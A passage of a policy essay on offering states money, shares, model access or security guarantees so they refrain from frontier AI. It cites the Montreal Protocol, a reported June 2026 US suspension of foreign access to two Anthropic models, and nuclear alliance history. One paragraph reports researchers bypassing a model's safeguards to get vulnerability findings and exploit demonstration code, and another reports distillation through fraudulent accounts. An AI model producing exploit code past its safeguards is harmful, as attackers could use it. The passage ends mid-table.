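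Leading states will be most reluctant to share AI when it matters most to their security, which is also when other states will most want it. An offer should be easier for the leader to make early, while nobody is sure who will win. Bova and colleagues similarly find that, before a clear leader emerges, companies can often agree to a pledge that makes all of them better off and, in theory, guarantees full safety. Governments would still have to keep their promise after the winner was known, and payments can stop once the follower is no longer a threat.

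Bostrom concedes that rivals would not abandon their own projects in return for shares, though they might pursue them with less urgency or on a smaller scale. He calls open global investment "basically the status quo". Foreigners can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, yet European governments still want their own AI capacity. This suggests that the chance to invest in American AI isn't enough by itself to dissuade them, though the evidence is weak because nobody gave them shares in return for restraint.

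### Conditions that feel like threats

Sharing the benefits of AI without conditions does not restrain recipients from developing their own. If the provider can withdraw the benefits, recipients have to do what it wants or lose something they have come to rely on. The possibility of withdrawal makes benefit sharing useful for limiting the spread of frontier AI, but it also gives a government that fears dependence another reason to build its own.

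How coercive an offer feels will depend partly on what happens to a state that refuses. If a leader offers $4 billion a year for restraint and otherwise leaves the state alone, the state can refuse and be no worse off than before. Intelsat for AGI would also cut countries that are not in good standing out of AI-related trade, so a state that refused would lose something it already has. Both approaches can make acceptance the better choice, but the trade cutoff does so by making refusal worse. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leader might do this while appearing generous, by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread and then relaxing the restriction for countries that sign.

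O'Keefe suggests giving recipient countries the main role in choosing which benefits they want. That would probably help, though the AI leader would still write the conditions. O'Keefe also says that a state must not be able to leave a benefit-sharing agreement and keep the computing power and model weights it received.

The leader needs to be able to withhold benefits from a state that starts its own AI programme, but a wary state will want benefits that the leader cannot take back. One compromise might be to give the state a small permanent shareholding for each year it holds back. It would keep those shares if the deal collapsed, but would lose future ones if it started a programme. The shares would be safe only if the leader's government were unable or unwilling to confiscate them. Bostrom proposes protecting them through laws and treaties against nationalisation, and by spreading data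 centres over several countries. But a government that believed its survival was at stake might confiscate the shares despite these protections.

### What the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for

No government or company is known to have given another state money or shares in return for not building frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that even the unconditional initiatives were too small or too exclusive to count as a comprehensive global scheme, and the newer plans described above are still proposals. Any evidence on whether such deals work therefore has to come from other technologies.

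Intelsat is a precedent for joint ownership. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States committed in the early 1960s to a global satellite system under its leadership, partly to win a victory in the space race and influence world opinion. So a leading state may share ownership of a strategic technology when it expects to gain by it.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better precedent for paying countries in return for restraint. In 1990 its members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help developing ones pay for the phase-out. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so both countries had another reason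 to join.

Donors pledged $5.1 billion to the Multilateral Fund from 1991 to 2025, and the fund paid out $3.9 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It has approved projects in 144 countries and reports the phase-out of about 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much they damage ozone. That works out at less than $8,000 a tonne. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, says countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The members have also extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the old chemicals but warm the climate. The Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all of them met their first targets for reducing HFCs.

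The fund and the secretariat are describing their own work, and their totals can't show what developing countries would have done without the money. Still, the record is good. EIA, a campaign group that often criticizes the fund, agrees that developing countries were ahead of the required cuts in HCFCs, an older group of substitutes that still harm the ozone layer (EIA, 2025).

Donors have been less dependable lately. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* reports that donors had agreed on a record $1 billion three years earlier. The cut may be less serious than it looks, because the fund had been underspending. But a state deciding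 whether to close an AI programme in return for annual payments would notice that donors agreed to little more than half of the lowest estimate.

Monitoring was easier for ozone than it would be for AI, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the atmosphere regardless of what governments report. Even so, the Ozone Secretariat describes a continuing gap between reported and observed levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas.

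The bargain was also easier. Developing countries gave up particular chemicals but could still have refrigerators, so the fund only had to help with the cost of switching. A state that wants frontier AI for security has no comparable substitute. The fund shared power as well as money, since developing countries have half the seats on the committee that approves its spending. The donors were also giving up the same chemicals, on a faster schedule. Under most of the AI proposals, the countries that pay would keep building the technology they were paying others to forgo.

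## Access to frontier models, and what happens when it is withdrawn

Governments are more likely to be offered access to someone else's frontier AI than money for not having their own. Companies already sell access, so the provider gives up little and may even profit. Good access could weaken the case for a national model if the government expects it to last. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign users of two of the world's most capable models, with immediate effect. Governments' responses are the best evidence so far on whether unreliable access makes them want their own models.

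### Four kinds of access

Users usually access a frontier model remotely, by sending requests to servers that the developer controls. The developer can also run a copy of the model inside the user's country while keeping control of it, or give the user the weights. A provider can instead sell or rent out computing power and leave the user to find a model.

| Form | What the user can do | What could leak | Who can switch it off |
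|---|---|---|---|
| Remote connection | Use the model within the developer's rules | Outputs, which a rival can use to train an imitation | The developer, its cloud provider or their government |
| Local copy under the developer's control | The same, while keeping data in the country | Outputs, and the weights if someone breaks the protection | The developer, if the copy needs its regular approval; the host government can also close the site |
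| Weights handed over | Run, alter and copy the model, and remove its safeguards | The whole model | Only the user |
| Computing power | Run any available model and, with enough chips, train one | Chips, through smuggling or secret rental to others | The owner, if the user rents; a seller can only refuse to supply more |

A customer with a remote connection never sees the weights but can still distil the model by training another model on enough of its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Providers can limit the number of questions, hide the model's reasoning and look for suspicious patterns. But if a whole civil service used the model, distillation might be easy to hide in the ordinary traffic.

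A local copy deals with worries about data leaving the country. The developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, and can keep the ability to shut the copy down by requiring it to renew its licence regularly. A copy that needed no licence would keep running through a dispute, but the developer couldn't stop anyone misusing it, and a determined government would have the machines and plenty of time to extract the weights.

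Of these arrangements, only handing over weights itself spreads frontier AI. Owning chips comes closest, because a country with enough of them can train its own model. But that independence fades as the chips age, because the country falls further behind each year if the seller refuses to supply the next generation.

### What the United States offered

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, a limit a government could double by agreeing to American security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the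 most powerful closed models. It mainly controlled supply, but it also rewarded countries that cooperated.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It objected, among other things, to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. In July an executive order created an export programme in which groups of American companies would put together complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government would support the sales with loans and diplomacy. The aim was to have other countries build on American technology instead of Chinese.

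The largest deals were in the Gulf. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI and several partners planning to develop the first gigawatt. That November the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of the number planned for a single European gigafactory. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements meant largely to keep the technology away from China.

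No country was asked to refrain from training its own frontier model as part of these programmes. The Emirates accepted American chips and kept releasing national models, such as K2 Think in September 2025. Those models are well short of the frontier, so they don't show that access fails to discourage frontier programmes. The deals don't show that it succeeds either, because the Emirates never had to choose between access and a frontier programme.

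Anthropic offered Claude Mythos more selectively. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, would join. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relying on the Financial Times, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*.

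Anthropic extended Mythos access to organisations it chose, many of them companies and nonprofits whose software other people rely on. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. People often describe this as an extension to fifteen partner countries, but it was not an agreement between governments. A country could have several users of Mythos even if Anthropic had promised its government nothing.

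### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Washington time, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

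Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but its other models kept working. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, which turned out to be that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's findings are right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something a Chinese model could already do.

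Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it said the government's own testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The administration was also already in a dispute with the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security caution.

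For an allied government, either explanation is discouraging. Nobody had accused Britain or Canada of misusing Fable 5. The January 2025 rule had put both in the most trusted group of countries, but the June order treated them the same as China. A foreign user could lose access because of a technical finding by an American company or an argument between two American institutions, and could do nothing to prevent it.

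The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of the official letter quoted by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, after 18 days, the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

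*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Foreign users regained access to the model, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

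Access to Mythos 5 took longer to restore. Lutnick wrote in his letter that exporting either model "no longer required" a licence, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Yet when Anthropic announced the change, it had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still talking to the government about its international partners. A company that wants good relations with its government may hold back a product without a legal order. OpenAI, for instance, at first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners because the government asked it to.

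### What governments said, and what they paid for

Allied politicians reacted quickly, and most concluded that their countries should rely less on AI controlled by others. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". A European Commission spokesperson called the order another illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to New Space Economy's *Why does the Anthropic restriction make sovereign AI harder to ignore* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, also reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member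 of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

Governments first asked for the models back. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, and European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). India also kept seeking access to Mythos 5. These governments evidently still thought American AI was worth having, even after seeing how quickly they could lose it.

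Much of the money that the press mentioned alongside the shutdown predated it. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. The EU's plans for computing centres date back to 2025. Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026) dates Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund to April, the same month as a Canadian plan. Britain published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware in early June. By late July the British fund had invested in three startups, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026).

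British spending habits hadn't changed much either. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that 90% of the government's cloud spending goes to the big American providers. Boost wants some of that business, so his figure deserves a little caution, but the government had recently signed large contracts with Amazon and Google.

India offers the strongest evidence that the order changed policy. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that within weeks the government had asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the national AI strategy. Officials also began reviewing the IndiaAI Mission, the main public programme, which TelecomLive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* links to the American decision. The IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that India could not wait for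 access to Mythos and had learned to test critical code with other models that were 60–70% as capable. Gupta (2026) adds in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that the ministry was speeding up work on Indian frontier models.

Some of India's apparent response to the ban was already planned or under way. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) presented government support for a dozen developers as a reaction to the ban, but in February the government's press office, PIB, had already described 12 Indian models in development. Sahoo's *Finance Ministry Clears Outlay of Rs 1.25 lakh cr For Semiconductor Mission* (2026) reports that on 30 June the finance ministry cleared ₹1.25 trillion for a second round of support for chip manufacturing, which the government had announced in its last budget.

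By August the number of Indian models with government backing had risen to 20, including eight small language models. The backing came through the existing IndiaAI Mission, which had also approved about 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Meta used about 31 million hours to train a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024. The Indian projects may be useful, but they have less computing power than a frontier programme needs.

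The budget was correspondingly small before June. India approved ₹103.7 billion for the mission over five years, but *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that India cut one year's allocation from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and set aside ₹10 billion, a little over $100 million, for the next. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that some Indians proposed a fund of $5 billion a year in the debate after the order. The next national budget, due in February 2027, will show whether the government takes anything on that scale seriously.

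A change in purchasing may come sooner. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that in early November officials were considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models over foreign frontier systems. That would give Indian developers customers as well as grants, and American companies would lose business as a result of the June order.

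The episode is therefore good evidence that unreliable access makes governments want to depend less on one supplier, but weaker evidence that it makes them want to build frontier AI. None of the measures described here funds a programme to train a frontier model that a government had not already planned before June. Indian companies looked at open-weight models they could run on local machines, such as the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen. For Washington, that may be worse than a few more Indian models, but it does not increase the number of states building frontier AI.

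The June order was also a mild test. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so hardly anyone depended on it yet, and users could fall back on Anthropic's earlier models. Public budgets change slowly, so six months is too short to rule out a larger response. It is also impossible to observe what India or the EU would have spent without the order.

### Satellites, rockets and reactor fuel

The Global Positioning System (GPS) shows what can happen over a longer period. Europe had come to rely on GPS, which the American military ran with no guarantee of service to foreigners. The United States also deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, but in 2002 European governments still released money to develop Galileo.

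Europe built Galileo partly because it feared being cut off from GPS, but also for economic and political reasons. The Commission expected Galileo to create jobs and a market for European equipment, and aerospace companies wanted the contracts. President Chirac warned that without it Europe would become a vassal of the United States. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, after costing billions of euros. The United States had never cut Europe off from GPS, and by 2002 it was offering a better signal than before. Improving access may not stop a project that already has supporters and an industrial case.

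Europe developed the Ariane rocket after a more direct restriction. In the early 1970s France and West Germany were building two communications satellites, named Symphonie, but Europe's rocket kept failing. The United States agreed to launch them only as experiments, so that they couldn't compete commercially with Intelsat, the American-led organisation that Forethought takes as a model for sharing AI. The French used this to argue for a new European launcher. European governments approved Ariane in July 1973, and it first flew in December 1979.

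The American condition hurt because it denied Europeans the commercial use they wanted. But France had already wanted its own launcher for years, and the condition only made its case easier to argue. France paid around 60% of the cost of developing Ariane. West Germany was more willing to rely on American rockets. It supported Ariane as part of a deal in which its partners also backed the project it preferred, a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle.

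Reactor fuel is the most worrying precedent, because an interruption in supply helped sensitive technology spread. The United States enriched nearly all the uranium for power reactors outside the communist world, and its low prices had helped draw Sweden away from reactors better suited to making bombs. In July 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new long-term enrichment contracts because it had sold all its plants' capacity. It also made some existing foreign contracts conditional, including those for Brazil's planned reactors. In June 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel.

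Brazil had other motives. Its military government wanted to control the whole fuel cycle and was competing with Argentina, and the 1973 oil shock had made nuclear power more attractive. West German companies were eager to export. Europe had also begun enriching its own uranium before the Americans stopped taking new orders. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to work together in 1970, and France had founded a rival group, Eurodif, in 1973. The halt gave both groups a stronger case and more customers. It also shows that a supplier can lose its customers' trust without meaning to threaten anyone.

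These cases exaggerate how often somebody builds an alternative, because in each of them somebody did. Most countries that rely on GPS have never launched a navigation satellite. States that did build an alternative usually already had a project or an ambition to do so, and the unreliable supplier strengthened its supporters. The European, British and Indian plans of 2026 fit that pattern. Withdrawing access is probably most dangerous where a national programme exists but is short of political support.

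### How much risk a state should accept

An invented example shows how the chance of losing access affects a government's choice. Suppose access to foreign frontier AI is worth 10 a year, a national model would be worth 6 a year after costs, and a year in which the provider withdraws access costs the country 20. If p is the chance of withdrawal in any year, relying on access is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

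This is more than 6 only if p is below 4/30, or about 13%. The limit moves a lot when the inputs change.

| Assumption | Highest yearly chance of withdrawal the country should accept |
|---|---|
| Original example | 13% |
| A free model is available as a fallback, so withdrawal costs 5 | 27% |
| A national model is worth 9 a year | 3% |
| Withdrawal comes during a crisis and costs 100 | 4% |

The June interruption lasted about 5% of a year. If the harm were proportional to its length, a country with one such interruption every year would still get about 8.5 from access, more than 6. A government that cared only about average inconvenience would then have no reason to build its own model.

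Governments worry more about the timing of an interruption. A provider is most likely to withdraw access during a war or a dispute with the user, which is when the user needs it most. The row in which withdrawal causes a loss of 100 may therefore be closer to how a defence ministry thinks, and a long record of good service may not reassure the ministry.

Open-weight models weaken a provider's bargaining position, but they also make losing access less harmful. In the example, a good fallback doubles the risk a country should accept. A provider that wants others to stay out of frontier training might therefore benefit from leaving them a decent alternative in case they lose access.

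In the example, the country must also choose between access and a national model, as it would under a deal that offered access in return for restraint. Under the programmes of 2025 and 2026, a country could have both. It would then need a national model only as insurance, and could settle for a much weaker and cheaper one than it would need to replace American AI.

Restoring access may not reverse a country's decision to turn to alternatives. Once it has paid for data centres and trained engineers, continuing costs less than starting did. Gupta notes that Indian companies that moved to other models would face new testing, retraining and certification if they went back.

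### Making access harder to withdraw

A contract with the developer would not have helped in June, because Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and stopped only when its government ordered it to. Chatham House suggests that middle powers negotiate with frontier companies, exchanging specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access. Such a deal could protect a country if the company raised its prices or lost interest, but not if the US government ordered the company to withdraw access. The guarantee therefore has to come from the US government.

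A government-to-government agreement could limit the reasons for withdrawing access, require notice, keep existing services running during talks and provide compensation. In the example, a payment of 15 for a year without access would reduce the cost of withdrawal from 20 to 5 and raise the tolerable risk from 13% to 27%. The United States would no doubt insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave in June. Compensation would still help, because it would apply without anyone having to prove that the reason was false. But it would do little for a country that needed the model to defend itself.

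Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer quoted by Gupta, wants India to seek the treatment that close allies get, or at least a transparent framework based on agreements such as Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, four months before it lost access to Fable 5, so joining a friendly group is not enough unless the members' rights are written down. Access also depends on American law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' flagship products with little notice. A law that made the government show its evidence before suspending a product would mainly protect American companies, but their foreign customers would benefit too.

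Escrow would go further. The developer would leave an encrypted copy of the weights with a neutral third party, which would release it if the provider withdrew access without good cause. The provider would then gain less by withdrawing access, and the user would still have a model to run if it did. But the copy would need regular updates and a data centre able to run it, and someone would have to judge during a crisis whether the provider had good cause. Sending the weights abroad would also need permission from the United States, which could refuse it or later try to cancel it.

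More seriously, releasing the weights would cause the spread that the arrangement was meant to prevent. The third party could instead run the model itself and offer remote access, without giving the user the weights. Or it could hold an older model in escrow, one behind the frontier but good enough to keep hospitals and ministries working. Either offer would be more plausible than a promise to hand over the latest model, though a government that feared attack might find an older model poor protection.

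Using several suppliers is cheaper and needs nobody's consent. Suppose two suppliers each have a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year. The chance of losing both is 1% if the risks are independent, but it could be close to 10% if both suppliers obey the same government. In June, a customer that had left Anthropic for OpenAI would have found GPT-5.6 restricted as well. Using two American cloud companies to reach the same model would not have helped either, because the order applied wherever the servers were.

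Real diversity therefore means suppliers in different countries, or models that the user can run itself. At the G7 summit that month, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, promoted partnerships that guarantee "ownership of models, data, and local compute", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are stronger, and nobody can withdraw one that a country has already downloaded. But China could stop publishing new ones, and Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian consultant, told Gupta that the United States might read their widespread use as a political signal. For everyday services, such backups look like the best value of any remedy. They are least useful for the few military and security tasks where the newest models are far ahead.

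The remaining remedy is leverage, or control over something the provider needs. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain would be valuable in almost any future. More countries could also achieve this than could build a frontier model. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, while national AI projects are often in the low billions. A provider that wants to limit the number of frontier developers should welcome partners investing in chip equipment instead, since a partner that can retaliate against a cut-off has less need for its own model.

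Leverage did not prevent the June order, however. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips require. Organisations in both countries were reportedly expected to get Mythos, and both countries lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The 18-day interruption was probably too short for either government to threaten a close ally over, and ASML depends on American parts. Leverage may do more to make officials hesitate before they act, which would be hard to see from outside. The June order came so suddenly that probably no one in Washington had considered how the Dutch might respond.

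Countries without a chip industry may be able to bargain with energy. Chatham House thinks it plausible that power will be the main limit on AI by 2030, which would favour the Gulf states, with their cheap fuel, and cold countries such as Canada, Sweden and Finland, where data centres need less cooling. If American companies came to rely on data centres in those countries, the hosts could also withdraw access to them.

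## Promises to defend states that hold back

A security guarantee, unlike access to a foreign model, obliges another state to help the recipient in a war. The members of NATO, for example, have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The United States has also promised to defend many of its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, partly so that they wouldn't want their own. This arrangement is known as the nuclear umbrella.

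A promise to defend an ally could affect its demand for a weapon in three ways. It could substitute for the weapon by keeping the ally safe. The protector could also threaten to withdraw the promise if the ally starts a weapons programme. Or the promise could backfire by making the ally fear that its protector will drag it into a war. There is some evidence for each effect, all of it about nuclear weapons.

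### Protection in place of a weapon

The argument that security guarantees can replace nuclear weapons is that an ally that trusts its protector has little reason to pay for its own arsenal. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) tested this with a statistical comparison of many countries and a close study of South Korea's actions from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

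Simple counts look less encouraging. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a finding that 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, reports that five of America's 14 NATO allies had at least considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet Union's alliance, the Warsaw Pact. But great powers tend to protect states in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, and the counts can't show how many more would have wanted one without protection.

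More sophisticated studies try to allow for such differences but still disagree. Lanoszka describes one that found that states allied to a major power were less likely to acquire or even consider nuclear weapons. Another found that protection made little difference to whether a state had a weapons programme, and a later check on the whole literature found only a weak correlation.

Lauren Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* explains why formal defence treaties, which researchers often use as a stand-in for protection, are a poor measure of it. The standard data on defence pacts leave out the 1953 treaty between the United States and South Korea because the Korean War never formally ended, although South Korea has one of the best-known American nuclear guarantees. Some studies also count 1945 pacts with Latin American states that involved no nuclear guarantee. Nor does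 a treaty's existence show whether the ally believes it. Estonia and Britain are both in NATO, but they may not be equally confident that the United States would fight for them.

A hypothetical example shows how much such errors can distort a comparison. Suppose 20 states have real protection and a 10% chance of seeking a bomb, while 20 others have no protection and a 30% chance. If a researcher who relies on treaties misclassifies five of the protected states and ten of the unprotected ones, the expected rates are 18% for the states labeled protected and 23% for those labeled unprotected. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about five, which would be easy to miss with so few states.

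Narang addresses part of this problem by distinguishing between alliances. The more precise and institutionalised an alliance with a nuclear power is, the less the protected state spends on defence and the less likely it is to pursue nuclear weapons. A study that treats all alliances alike would therefore understate the effect of the strongest ones.

Researchers also disagree about which states sought a bomb. Lanoszka complains that the usual data include Indonesia because of what its leaders said, but omit Japan, Italy and West Germany, which acquired or tried to acquire the means to make bomb material while deflecting international scrutiny. All three were American allies, so leaving them out makes protection look more effective than it was. Overall, the statistics favour the view that strong guarantees reduce demand somewhat, but they can't show by how much.

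### South Korea and the departing division

Drawing on archives, Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee more by the protector's conventional troops on their territory than by treaties or even nuclear weapons. In his account, allies become interested in getting a bomb when they expect those troops to leave.

South Korea is the clearest case. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee in his residence, and the United States refused to promise automatic retaliation if it happened again. Park was furious but did not start a nuclear programme. In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw one of its two infantry divisions, cutting its forces in the country from about 61,000 to 40,000. The number of American nuclear weapons there stayed the same. South Korea began studying nuclear weapons that year and started a programme in 1972.

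Lanoszka admits that no document directly connects the programme to the withdrawal. The sequence of events is still persuasive, because the North Korean threat had been serious for years while the American presence had changed. But American overtures to China were also frightening Park in the same period, so the withdrawal may not have been the only cause.

The United States discovered the programme in late 1974. The Ford administration threatened to stop financing a South Korean nuclear power plant and pressed France and Canada to withhold sensitive technology. It also reassured Park that the remaining troops would stay. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and abandoned most of the work. But President Carter took office in 1977 with a plan to remove all American ground forces, which revived suspicions about South Korea's intentions. South Korean scientists were still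 breaking inspection rules in the early 1980s.

Bleek and Lorber treat South Korea as a case where a guarantee worked, while Lanoszka uses it to show that allied programmes are hard to stop. Both readings fit the facts fairly well. Protection seems to have kept South Korea from wanting a bomb until its protector reduced that commitment. Restoring confidence then took economic pressure as well as promises about troops, even though the country was poor and its programme had barely begun. Lanoszka concludes that preventing an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than getting rid of it. If this is also true of AI, a leader should make its offer before a government has hired the engineers.

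### Threatening to withdraw protection

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that protection alone may not be enough to stop an ally from building nuclear weapons. On this view, an ally in a dangerous place will always worry that its protector may leave, so it will want both protection and a bomb. The protector has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds the bomb and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces.

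Gerzhoy's evidence comes from West Germany, which hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and many American nuclear weapons. Yet in the 1950s it joined France and Italy in a short-lived plan to develop nuclear weapons, and for years it would not rule them out. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, met Rainer Barzel, who led the chancellor's party in parliament. Rostow warned that if West Germany rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty and defended itself with its own bomb, it would break up the alliance and might well be destroyed itself. Gerzhoy thinks threats of this kind forced the country to sign the treaty.

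Lanoszka disputes this. West German leaders had already decided against an independent arsenal, and Barzel apparently left the warning out of his written account of the meeting to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, many conservatives feared it would leave their country "defenseless" against Moscow. West Germany signed in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and Brandt wanted to sign mainly to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. By then the superpowers had made concessions, such as letting European inspectors carry out the checks. According to an American document from the time, the *absence* of pressure made Germans less emotional about the treaty.

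The two accounts have more in common than they appear to. Lanoszka accepts that West German leaders feared isolation, and quotes Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr, who thought it very serious to strain relations with "our protector, the United States". An ally that depends on a protector can foresee the consequences of defiance without being told. The explicit threats Gerzhoy describes are harder to connect to the decision. He and Jonas Schneider argued about the case again in *The United States and West Germany’s Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

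Threats also risk frightening an ally into wanting a weapon. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and foreign policy experts from 16 European NATO countries rated their support for their country having its own nuclear weapons from one to five. The average was about 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined an American president announcing that the United States would not defend their country, and to 2.18 when the president made the same threat but would relent if the country spent more on defence. Nearly half said the American alliance was the main reason their government was not pursuing nuclear weapons, but most opposed doing so even without the alliance.

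The sample was small, and the conditional threat concerned military budgets, not a weapons programme. But the results suggest that a protector does less harm when it gives the ally a way to keep its protection. In *The only choice is both choices*, Korda (2018) similarly concludes from historical cases that a protector should combine assurance with coercion.

When a protector rewards restraint, its allies can gain by appearing to consider developing the technology themselves. According to *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017), Japan studied the feasibility of nuclear weapons in the late 1960s, then leaked the studies to the Americans to secure an extension of their defence treaty.

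### When protection frightens the protected

Sukin's survey experiment tests whether an ally can trust its protector too much. Between April and May 2021, 1,233 people in Britain read about a Russian attack on a NATO country. Sukin randomly varied whether Russia had used nuclear or conventional weapons, whether the American response would be nuclear or conventional, and whether British military officials thought that response very likely or very unlikely. Participants then said whether they approved of further British investment in nuclear weapons.

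| What participants read about the American response | Approved of British nuclear investment |
|---|---|
| Nuclear response likely | 36% |
| Nuclear response unlikely | 33% |
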